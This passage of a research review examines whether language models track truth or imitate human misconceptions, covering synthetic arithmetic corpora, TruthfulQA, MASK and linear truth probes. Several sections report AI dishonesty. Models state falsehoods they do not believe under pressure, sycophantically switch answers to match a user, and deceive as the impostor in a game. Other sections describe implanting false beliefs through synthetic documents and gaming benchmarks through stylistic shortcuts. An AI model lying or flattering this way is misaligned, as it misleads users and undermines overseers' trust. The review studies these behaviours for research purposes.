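A further experiment kept the list of possible false answers fixed and changed only how the corpus chose among them. In the easiest case to learn, the last digit of one number in the problem determines which offset the false answer contains. Harder versions use the sum of two or three last digits. In the hardest, the choice depends on all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned it. For this experiment Krestnikov used larger models based on Qwen3, a more recent transformer design, and tested them on new problems. At 474 million parameters the shares were:

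| How the corpus chooses the false answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By all the numbers in the problem | 54.8% |
| By the sum of three last digits | 48.8% |
| By the sum of two last digits | 49.2% |
| By one last digit | 43.4% |

A pattern that the model can learn thus lowers the share from about 55% to about 43%. Both figures stay roughly the same for models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

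Even so, the model favors the correct answer over the false one that the one-digit pattern selects, giving it about 64 percent when only those two are compared. Combining the two averages puts roughly 43 percent of the probability on the correct answer, 24 percent on the selected false one, and the remaining third on other false answers. A model that had fully learned both the arithmetic and the pattern would put 50 percent on each of the first two. The correct answer's low share may therefore come partly from weaker arithmetic. Krestnikov can't separate this from a real shift towards falsehood, because the random and one-digit corpora contained different problems and only the relative probabilities are available.

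The conditions also differ in the number of possible errors. The two conditions above 50 percent draw on the full list of about 17 false answers, while the digit patterns use a table of ten. Among the digit patterns alone, making the choice harder to learn raised the share only to about 50 percent. The evidence that predictable errors do better than unpredictable ones is good, but the 12-point swing probably overstates the effect of predictability.

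### Wikipedia paragraphs and written answers

Krestnikov also tested text outside mathematics by altering 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. One version replaced each name with a random name of the same type. The other used the same replacement for a name throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of true and consistently altered text favoured the true paragraph in 46 to 49 percent of pairs, so they showed no preference for it.

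For random substitutions the figure was about 70 percent, but it has no clear meaning. A paragraph can go wrong in so many ways that a model that only copied frequencies would rank the correct version higher in nearly every comparison. The correct version's share of the total probability is a useful measure for arithmetic but little help for ordinary prose. Even a paragraph with a single name has about 2,800 possible false versions, and an 86-million-parameter model trained only on true text gave the correct version 5.6 percent of the total.

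Krestnikov also had the mathematics models write their own solutions, always choosing the most probable next character. At 86 million parameters, the model trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of new problems, and the one trained with a coherent rule solved 35.5 percent. The gap appeared at every size, including sizes at which the share shows no preference. Random errors help here too because they split the false probability among many wrong answers, so a correct answer can be the most probable one while holding less than half of the total. This makes the model more useful, though it also makes it harder to measure what training favors.

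### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Two years earlier, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, had shown how large that benefit can be. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers to predict the next move in human games from the chess site Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The outcome depended on *temperature*, which controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At temperature 1, the model plays each move with the probability it assigns to that move, and near 0 it always plays the most probable one. Near 0, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

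The explanation is that a model at temperature 0 always plays the move it predicts is most common, as if the players had voted. A network that fits the data perfectly predicts the average of what all the players would do, so at temperature 1 it can't do better than the best of them. Suppose that in some position 40 percent of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among six worse ones. Each mistake then has a probability of only 10 percent, so at temperature 0 the model always plays the best move. But if the other 60 percent all make the same mistake, the model makes it every time and does worse than the average player it learned from.

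Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average and by more than 5 in some positions, as one would expect if weak players mostly play sensibly but blunder at critical moments. Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed to improve because stronger players vary less. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player with such slips. The researchers also stress that removing errors this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

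Image classifiers had already shown the same tolerance for scattered mistakes. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one, and a network trained on them still recognised more than 90 percent of new digits. Accuracy also stayed high when the false labels favoured particular digits, until the most common false label was about as frequent as the true one.

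### Averaging leaves shared mistakes in place

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended this work from chess to facts. They invented a world of people and places, created simulated experts who each knew part of it, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on what the experts wrote. When each expert was right about only 20 percent of the facts but made separate mistakes, a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered over 80 percent of questions correctly.

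Real non-experts often share a misconception, and then a majority vote gives the wrong answer. A model can still learn the right answer if people write mostly about what they know. If one person in twenty understands a legal question but lawyers write most of the text about it, the correct answer is the most common one in the corpus even though most people would get it wrong. In the simulations, models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough specialists and they wrote mainly about their own fields, even though each knew no more than a tenth of the facts. However, the simulated experts seem to have made their mistakes independently, so the experiment is more direct evidence for the value of specialists than for how a model overcomes a popular error.

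How much averaging helps depends on how strongly errors correlate. If *n* forecasters have errors of equal variance, and each pair of them correlates at *r*, their average keeps this fraction of the variance:

r + (1 − r)/n

According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.2, averaging 100 people's forecasts removes about 79 percent of the error variance, and no number of people can remove more than 80 percent. The study found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of the language models GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, so averaging their forecasts removes only about 15 percent.

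Voting among language models fails for the same reason in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the others often outvoted it. Neither result establishes that the models copied their shared mistakes from people, because similar training or a tempting answer option could also cause them.

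### Human misconceptions are coherent, but there are many of them

Education research supports the suggestion from Gapminder's surveys that people's errors follow patterns. A student who writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has added the numerators and then the denominators, and will probably do the same on the next problem. Psychologists have studied such errors as faulty procedures since Brown and Burton's work in 1978. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 documented faulty procedures into programs, including a rule that √(a² + b²) equals a + b. The bracket rule in Krestnikov's corpus is also a documented student error.

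Each student may follow a consistent rule, but the rules differ between students. A corpus written by all of them would resemble Krestnikov's experiment with several false rules, in which the correct answer was more probable than any single false answer, although training gave it no larger share overall. A model that gives its most probable answer would then usually be right. The risk of a wrong answer is greatest where one misconception dominates, as with the vaccination question, and it grows when that misconception is more common in the text than the truth.

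Wrong answers that follow a coherent rule can also be as unpredictable as random ones to a model that fails to infer the rule. Chen and colleagues showed nine models a student's wrong answer and asked what the same student would answer to a differently worded problem. The models solved 66 percent of such problems correctly but predicted only 40 percent of the students' answers. In Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters learned algebra misconceptions from worked solutions, but not from wrong final answers alone, however much data they were given. Much everyday text gives a wrong conclusion without the reasoning behind it, which may make procedural errors like these harder to learn, but doesn't stop a model from learning a simple false claim that many people repeat in the same form.

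### From small models to large ones

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and the results may not apply to them. The largest models in the experiments have about 3 billion parameters and went through less than half of their training data. The preference for truth over random errors may depend on the network's design, since a model with an older design and about 413 million parameters showed it only marginally on new problems.

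The corpora also lack much of what surrounds a claim in real text. Mathematical truth follows rules, so a network can predict the correct answer to a problem it has never seen. A person's date of birth follows no such rule, so the network has to memorise the true date just as it would a false one. It may favour the true date only because that date is repeated while the errors vary, as in the fictional world of Abreu and colleagues. But many real facts have consequences elsewhere. If a false rule leads to contradictions in engineering, accounting and physics, a model trained on the whole corpus may be more likely to reject it. When Krestnikov added checks that tied coherent errors to other kinds of problem, pair accuracy in the smallest model rose from 47 to 71 percent. That test did not include the share, so the rise could be another product of the measure.

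Larger models show a similar sensitivity to consistency. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned language models on artificial documents that asserted a false claim. Whether the models adopted the claim depended mostly on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated it directly, while the apparent credibility of their sources had little effect. This supports the concern about coherent falsehood, although falsehoods are easier to implant by fine-tuning on documents that agree on them than by mixing them with an equal amount of truth.

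Krestnikov measured only the models' outputs, and a model that imitates mistakes may still hold the information needed to avoid them. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the move a player of a given rating would make. They chose positions in which it blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. Linear probes identified 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, with about 96 percent accuracy at every setting. They then retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into a move. This raised the rate of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. An output layer trained only on internal states from the highest setting raised it almost as much, to 80.0 percent.

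Maia-2 therefore kept what it needed to play well while it imitated a weak player, much as Hubinger's M⁻ works out the truth as a step toward giving the answer a human would give. But it learned from strong players as well as weak ones, and the test used only positions it could solve at its highest skill setting. Jiao and colleagues leave open whether language models work the same way. If they do, a model could repeat a popular error even when its activations contain enough information to correct it.

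## TruthfulQA and the misconceptions that grew with model size

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models repeat popular errors. It used 817 short questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, in 38 categories ranging from health and law to proverbs and conspiracy theories. Larger models generally gave fewer true answers than smaller ones in the same family. A model that simulates human beliefs would show this pattern, because larger models predict human text better. By the end of 2021, however, a newer family of models showed the opposite trend.

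The benchmark targets *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. Other errors come from a lack of skill. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14,812 when multiplying 1241 by 123 (the correct answer is 152,643) because it had not learned to multiply reliably. A larger model should make fewer mistakes of that kind. But if people who write about broken mirrors often mention bad luck, a larger model should repeat the superstition more reliably. Such misconceptions are coherent errors, which Krestnikov's models mostly failed to filter out.

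### From questions to scores

To find questions that produce imitative falsehoods, the researchers used the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, as a target. They wrote questions that they expected some people to get wrong, tried them on the target, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then drew on this experience to write another 380, which they kept without testing.

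The researchers judged the answers themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. They counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as true. They therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative, meaning it told the reader something relevant to the question.

One TruthfulQA question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative. The next size up answered that a mirror reflects light and that you can't see anything if you smash it. The 6.7-billion-parameter model answered that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces, which counts as mostly true on the judges' scale. The largest model answered with the superstition that you will have seven years of bad luck.

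| Model | Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 1.3 billion | 37.9% | 74.5% | 16.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 2.7 billion | 40.0% | 78.9% | 21.9% |
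| GPT-Neo/J | 6 billion | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% |
| A person with internet access | | 94% | | 87% |

GPT-Neo/J is a family of models similar to GPT-3 but trained on different text. In both families, the share of true answers falls with size, but the share of answers that are both true and informative does not. For GPT-3, true but uninformative answers fell from 22.8 to 2.2 percent, which accounts for the whole decline in true answers. The small models gave more true answers because they more often said nothing that could be false, not because they knew more.

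A multiple-choice version removes the advantage of empty answers by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to prewritten true and false answers. Larger models did worse there too, so giving fewer empty answers can't fully explain their lower scores. But no model did significantly better than random guessing, so the smaller models showed little knowledge that the larger ones could have lost.

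### Evidence that the models were imitating people

Odd wording can also produce a false answer. To check for this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question so that it kept its form but no longer involved a misconception. GPT-3 answered that people can use broomsticks for flying, but when the question was about mops instead, it answered that people can use them to clean floors. Larger models in every family did better on these control questions.

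The TruthfulQA researchers also reworded the original questions. GPT-3 answered both versions of one question by claiming that goldfish have a three-second memory, and overall scores hardly changed. The researchers had never used GPT-Neo/J to select questions, yet its truthfulness showed a similar decline as model size increased. When they compared the largest model from each of four families, they found that for 83 percent of the questions, at least two of the four gave a false and informative answer. That figure doesn't show whether the models gave the same false answer, as we would expect if they shared a misconception.

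The control questions are the strongest part of this case because the edits remove the myth but keep the grammar. However, Lin and colleagues had kept many of the original questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, and they deliberately made the controls straightforward, so some of the gap between the two sets comes from how they chose the questions. They also accept that the tests can't rule out a weakness related to the questions' meaning rather than their wording.

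### How selection exaggerated the trend

Choosing questions because one model fails them makes that model look worse than it is. Suppose two models each answer half of a set of questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If researchers drop every question the first model gets right, that model scores zero on the rest while the second still scores 50 percent, although neither is better.

The 380 untested questions show roughly how large this effect is. Lin and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 for truth. On all 817 questions, GPT-3's average fell with each increase in model size, from 0.330 for the smallest model to 0.209 for the largest. On the untested questions, it fell from 0.378 to 0.316 to 0.258, then rose to 0.284 at 175 billion parameters. The decline from the second-largest model to the target therefore appears only when the tested questions are included. The earlier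 decline remains, and GPT-Neo/J also fell from 0.384 to 0.287 on the untested questions.

Selection therefore exaggerated the trend but doesn't fully explain it. The untested questions may not fully correct for selection, because the researchers wrote them after learning what kind of question GPT-3 got wrong.

### What happens when the prompt asks for the truth

The figures in the table come from a standard prompt containing a few trivia questions with correct answers. The researchers also tried a "helpful" prompt on the largest GPT-3. It presents the answers as those of a Professor Smith, who must avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. This prompt raised the share of true answers from 20.4 to 58.1 percent, the best result in the original tests.

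Most of the gain came from declining to answer. Informative answers fell from 97.6 to 63.3 percent, and answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2 to 21.4 percent. The model did not decline at random, since random refusals on that scale would have removed over a third of its true and informative answers, and their share rose instead. It therefore seems to have had some information about which answers were doubtful, and the standard prompt did not bring it out.

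Other prompts changed the content of the answers. Only 10.9 percent of answers were true and informative when the prompt included examples written like a conspiracy theorist, compared with 24.0 percent when it presented the answer as part of a blog post. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the false answers can't simply be its fixed view of the world. One hypothesis is that a prompt such as the professor's selects a truthful persona.

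### Newer models reverse the trend

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, tested DeepMind's Gopher family on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA where guessing gives 22.6 percent. With the original prompt and no list of options, accuracy rose from 22.5 percent at 1.4 billion parameters to 25.3 at 7.1 billion and 27.3 at 280 billion. This rise was small and left the largest model less than five points above guessing. Accuracy also rose with size under three other set-ups. These were base models, and DeepMind had assembled their training text about a year before the benchmark appeared, so neither post-training nor leaked answers explain the improvement.

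Solved examples helped the largest model much more than increasing model size had. With the answer options listed in the prompt, the model scored 29.5 percent, and adding ten solved questions from the benchmark raised its score to 43.7 percent. The same examples made almost no difference to the smaller models. Examples from the benchmark also reveal that the questions are traps, and Lin and colleagues suspected that scores obtained with them would overstate a model's truthfulness outside the benchmark.

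All the Gopher models learned from the same collection of text, so size explains the rise within the family, but not why scores fell with size in GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J. Rae and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 did badly because the benchmark had targeted it, and that Gopher's more representative training text let it benefit from scale. Lin and colleagues noted that this text was filtered more strongly for high-quality, scientific sources. Such a filter would plausibly leave fewer myths to imitate, though no experiment changed the filter alone.

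A model from Anthropic allows a cleaner comparison of results before and after post-training. The base model's accuracy fell with size, as Lin and colleagues had found with other models. Anthropic then trained the model to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. After that, accuracy rose with size among the largest versions. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that GPT-3 models trained with human feedback to search the web gave true and informative answers more often as they grew, while GPT-3 alone did not, even with TruthfulQA's helpful prompt.

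These early gains looked slow. Extending a straight line through the scores of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model trained on human preferences, gave a projected score of only 48 percent on the multiple-choice test for a model with 10^20 parameters, compared with 95 percent for people. Lin and colleagues correctly expected faster progress.

### A contest to find tasks that get worse with scale

The decline on TruthfulQA also encouraged a search for other cases of *inverse scaling*, where larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest, described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), that drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. They sorted the winning tasks by likely cause and placed only one under unwanted imitation, where a model learns human mistakes from its training text.

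That task tests *modus tollens*, the inference from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P". For example, from "if John has a pet, then he has a dog" and "John has no dog", it follows that John has no pet. People often get this wrong. Small models correctly judged nearly all such conclusions valid, while larger ones rejected nearly all of them. But "yes" was the right answer to every question, so a small model that always said yes would score perfectly without using any logic. The largest of Google's PaLM models began to improve again, and GPT-4 was almost always right.

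Performance on other winning tasks also changed direction at larger sizes, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that a trend among small models may reverse in large ones. The trend did not reverse on every task. GPT-4 still did worse than chance when told to end a quotation with an unexpected word, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" in "absence makes the heart grow fonder". This shows that common text can still override an explicit instruction, although the failure concerns memorised wording rather than false belief.

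### Do base models still show the old pattern?

On multiple-choice questions, these misconceptions no longer grow with model size. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared TruthfulQA scores with general capability, as measured by other benchmarks, and found a correlation of 69.7 percent among base models and 81.2 percent among chat models, about the same as the correlation between math scores on two American college admission tests. More capable base models therefore tend to avoid more of these misconceptions, even without training as assistants.

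Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) revised the benchmark in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* and also concluded that the decline had disappeared, even in base models. They were less sure about the original task, in which a model writes its own answer without examples, because they lacked rigorous results for recent base models. Chat models scored substantially higher than base models of similar general ability, which Evans and colleagues took as evidence that post-training makes models more inclined to answer truthfully.

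Scale, prompting and post-training all contributed, in different ways. Scale was enough to reverse the trend in Gopher, though better training text probably helped. Prompting reduced falsehoods without making a model larger, though in GPT-3 it did so mainly by making the model decline to answer. Post-training made scores rise with size instead of fall in Anthropic's models, and it still raises the scores of base models that already improve with scale. For later models, the effects of size and data are hard to separate because larger models are usually trained on newer, more carefully selected text.

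### What a high score means now

According to Evans and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on the revised benchmark by January 2025. More recent scores are a poor guide to how the best models perform. The highest score on one public leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9 percent, from Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, a small model, so the leaderboard evidently leaves out the strongest ones.

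The revision responded to a flaw in the multiple-choice format. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple procedure could in theory score 79.6 percent without seeing the question. For instance, if two options say the same thing in different words, neither can be the only correct answer. Evans and colleagues therefore reduced each question to one true and one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version, which suggested to them that models had not relied on such tricks. This is weak evidence, because guessing between two options also gives a higher score than guessing among five.

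The new version has its own shortcuts. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9 percent accuracy without seeing any question. Most of its success came from negations, since the true answer to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens. They also cite a language model that reached 83 percent after training on the answer options alone. That model could have used factual knowledge as well as style, so its score doesn't show how much style alone helps.

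These stylistic cues can mislead methods that learn to detect truth from the benchmark. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on language models' internal representations of the answers, then tested them on new questions where the false answer had the style of a true one. The classifier using Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer 26.7 percent of the time. When they trained it on a subset of 476 questions chosen to remove the cues, it reached 45.0 percent, still slightly worse than guessing.

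Removing cues doesn't fix *contamination*, where a model has seen a test's questions or answers during training. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and the 476-question subset comes from the same public file. A human-belief simulator that had memorised corrections to these myths would look like a truth-tracker on the benchmark but still repeat other myths. High scores from recent models are therefore weaker evidence than Gopher's small gain, which came before the answers were available.

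### The MASK benchmark separates honesty from accuracy

Even a perfect score on TruthfulQA wouldn't show whether a model says what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested this separately with about 1,500 examples. They first ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. Another prompt then pressures the model to state something else, for instance while it drafts a press statement. A second language model extracts the claim from each answer so a program can compare the claims.

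Suppose the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4 percent. A model that gives 15 percent both when asked neutrally and in a press statement is honest but inaccurate. One that gives 11.4 percent when asked neutrally but 4 percent in the press statement is accurate but dishonest. Among ten prominent models, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (correlation −0.60). The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because a model without a consistent belief can't be counted as lying, and smaller models more often lack one. The safest conclusion is that scale improved accuracy without improving honesty. The same contrast appears in studies of agreement with users.

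Later results suggest that honesty depends more on how developers train a model than on its size. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that greater scale or reasoning ability does not guarantee greater honesty, and that model families of similar size and accuracy differ widely in honesty. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3 percent for honesty, while the other models scored around 45 percent. *Lies We Can See* (2026) also reports high MASK scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but across the 12 models in that study, these scores did not significantly predict how often a model won as the impostor in a game of deception.

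MASK also can't distinguish a model that tracks truth from one that simulates human belief. It measures belief by whether a model answers a neutral question consistently, so a model that always repeated a popular misconception would count as honest but inaccurate. It does show that many models give the right answer in one setting and a false one in another, as one would expect if the viewpoint a model expresses depends on context.

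### What a reversed trend says about pretraining

Larger base models now repeat fewer popular misconceptions than smaller ones, reversing the earlier trend. This counts against the idea that pretraining simply teaches a model to give the most popular answer, because such a model would make more popular errors as it got better at predicting people. The new trend is what we would expect if models tracked truth and larger models knew more.

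But a better simulator could produce the same pattern. Lin and colleagues drew their true answers from Wikipedia and other published sources, so someone had already written down the correction for each question. A small model may not have learned the superstition about mirrors, while a larger one repeats it. A still larger one may distinguish superstitious writers from careful ones and predict the careful ones on factual questions. McKenzie and colleagues describe a similar sequence for tasks where models learn an easier, wrong version before the right one. Applying it to TruthfulQA is a guess, but it would explain both the decline and the recovery without any change in what pretraining favours.

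These 817 questions can't distinguish a model that tracks the truth from one that predicts what well-informed people would say, and checked training labels have the same limitation. The early decline in truthfulness is just as ambiguous, because GPT-3 may have represented the right answer internally while writing the popular one, much as Maia-2 did with chess moves.

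## Linear truth directions and how far they generalize

Researchers have to examine a model's activations to find out whether it represents the right answer while writing the popular one. Most look for a *truth direction*, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. If a model has one, a linear probe can classify a statement as true or false by how far the model's activations for it lie along that direction.

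Truth directions are easy to find, but it is hard to tell what they represent. Researchers train and test most truth probes on statements such as "Paris is in France", which are true and believed by almost everyone. A direction that represented common belief would pass the same tests, so only statements where the truth differs from what most people believe can show which of the two a direction represents.

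### Finding a direction from two averages

The simplest way to find a truth direction is to subtract one average from another. Suppose a network has only two activations and produces these values for four statements:

| Statement | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 4) | 26 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | (1, 2) | 14 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −2) | −14 |
| Tokyo is in France | (−1, −4) | −26 |

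The true statements average (1, 3) and the false ones average (−1, −3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, 6). To score a statement, the probe multiplies the first activation by 2 and the second by 6, then adds the results. A positive score means "true". The calculation is the same in a real network, except that each word has thousands of activations and researchers first subtract the average over all statements so that zero lies between the two groups.

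This probe classifies all four statements correctly, but it relies mostly on the second activation. Suppose that activation depends on how closely people associate the two places, while the first depends on whether the statement is true. "Paris is not in France" is false but names two closely associated places, so its activations might be (−1, 4). The probe scores it 22 and classifies it as true. "Paris is not in Japan" is true, but its activations might be (1, −2), which the probe scores −10 and classifies as false.

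Adding the negated version of each statement to the training data solves the problem. The true statements now average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the new direction is (2, 0), which has no association component.

### Early probes and the word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained an early truth probe in 2023, using a small neural network rather than a linear classifier. It was more accurate than the language model's own predictions, but Schouten, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) that its output also correlated with sentence length and word frequency. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes failed on negated statements, even when the training data included some.

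Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models using simple, uncontroversial statements. They trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the probes were over 95 percent accurate, although the two topics have little in common apart from truth and falsehood.

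Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were only measuring how likely a text was. The likely ending of a negated statement is often false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigned "France" a higher probability than any other country. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such statements, so the truth direction must contain something more than likelihood.

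Moving a model's activations along the direction also changed its answers. The researchers asked a model to label statements as true or false, and added the truth direction to its activations for the false ones. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction computed from averages scored 0.85. One found by logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, scored 0.33, even though the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate. But a direction computed from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, so changing a model's answers this way is weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

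In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation for why probes failed on negated statements. They found two directions, a general one that separates true statements from false ones with or without "not", and another that reverses when a statement is negated. In the toy example, these are the first and second activations. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two.

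The mixture depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction dominated. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning it ranked almost every pair backwards, like the toy probe. In the middle layers it ranked them correctly.

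How far truth directions generalize also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency Levinstein and Herrmann observed came from weak models rather than weak probes. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe only slightly better than chance would pass.

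Probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so training creates the structure that the probes find. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that a single direction falls further behind a full linear probe when a model has learned fewer of the facts. None of this is evidence that the probes track truth rather than consensus, because a more capable model has learned more about both.

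### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how far truth directions extend beyond simple facts. They collected statements of five kinds:

- *Definitional*: a triangle has three sides.
- *Empirical*: water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- *Logical*: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- *Fictional*: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
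- *Ethical*: telling a jury the correct information was not wrong.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind of statement worked well on the others. A probe trained on definitions, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. This breadth doesn't especially favour truth over consensus, because a direction for "what an informed person would accept here" would also cover all five kinds. Frodo never existed, so the statement about the ring is true only within a story that people know. The ethical labels record what people generally recognize as right or wrong.

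Ying and colleagues then tested two kinds of lie. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions and treated its answers as its beliefs. They repeated the questions with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. If the model changed its answer to match the user's, they counted this as a lie. In the honest examples used for comparison, the user favoured the model's original answer.

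The user therefore agrees with the model's final answer in both the honest and the dishonest examples. A probe that measured the user's belief would have an AUROC of 0.5, while one that measured the model's original belief would have an AUROC close to 1. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth reached only about 0.55. The result was similar when the researchers kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so that its original belief was also true.

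The probes may work badly in such a different setting, so this doesn't prove that they measure the user's belief. The multiple-choice format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements transfer to multiple-choice questions. A probe trained on sycophantic lies detected new ones with an AUROC above 0.95, so the model's activations do contain the missing information.

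The second kind of lie comes from an *expectation-inverted* set, in which a prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A false statement does what the user asked, so Ying and colleagues label it honest and label a true statement a lie. A probe that tracked literal truth would rank these examples backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while one that tracked what the prompt calls for would have an AUROC near 1. The probes again reached about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently. A probe trained on the inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, so it tended to rank those examples backwards.

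A probe trained on all the data together performed well on every dataset, and Ying and colleagues take this as evidence for a general truth direction. But such a probe has to accept "Paris is in France" as an ordinary statement and reject it when it comes from someone pretending to be dishonest. It therefore measures something closer to whatever the researchers counted as honest in each setting, not literal truth.

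### Why some probes transfer and others don't

Two probes can look unrelated and still agree about almost every statement. The usual way to compare their directions is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It treats every activation as equally important. In Ying and colleagues' data, however, most of the variation lay along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and differences between probes along the rest hardly affect their verdicts. The researchers therefore weighted the comparison by how the activations vary:

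similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here *a* and *b* are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which gives the variance of each activation and how the activations vary together.

Suppose the probes are (1, 5) and (1, −5). The first activation has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01, and they are uncorrelated. Ordinary cosine similarity is −0.92, so the probes look almost opposite. The weighted similarity is 0.995, because the second activation barely changes from one statement to the next.

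Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well a probe transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity. This is partly true by definition, because the weighted measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe separates true from false almost perfectly, another whose scores closely match it will do well too. Still, the result suggests that nearly perpendicular probes may be measuring much the same thing.

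Ying and colleagues looked for directions of different breadth by training a probe on all the data, removing its direction from the activations, and training another on what was left. The first general direction alone was 85 percent accurate on logical statements and 100 percent accurate on a test about insider trading. After removing several shared directions, they still found directions that worked for one kind of truth and hardly at all for the others. This range from general to specific, the "spectrum" in the paper's title, explains why some studies found a universal truth direction while others found separate ones.

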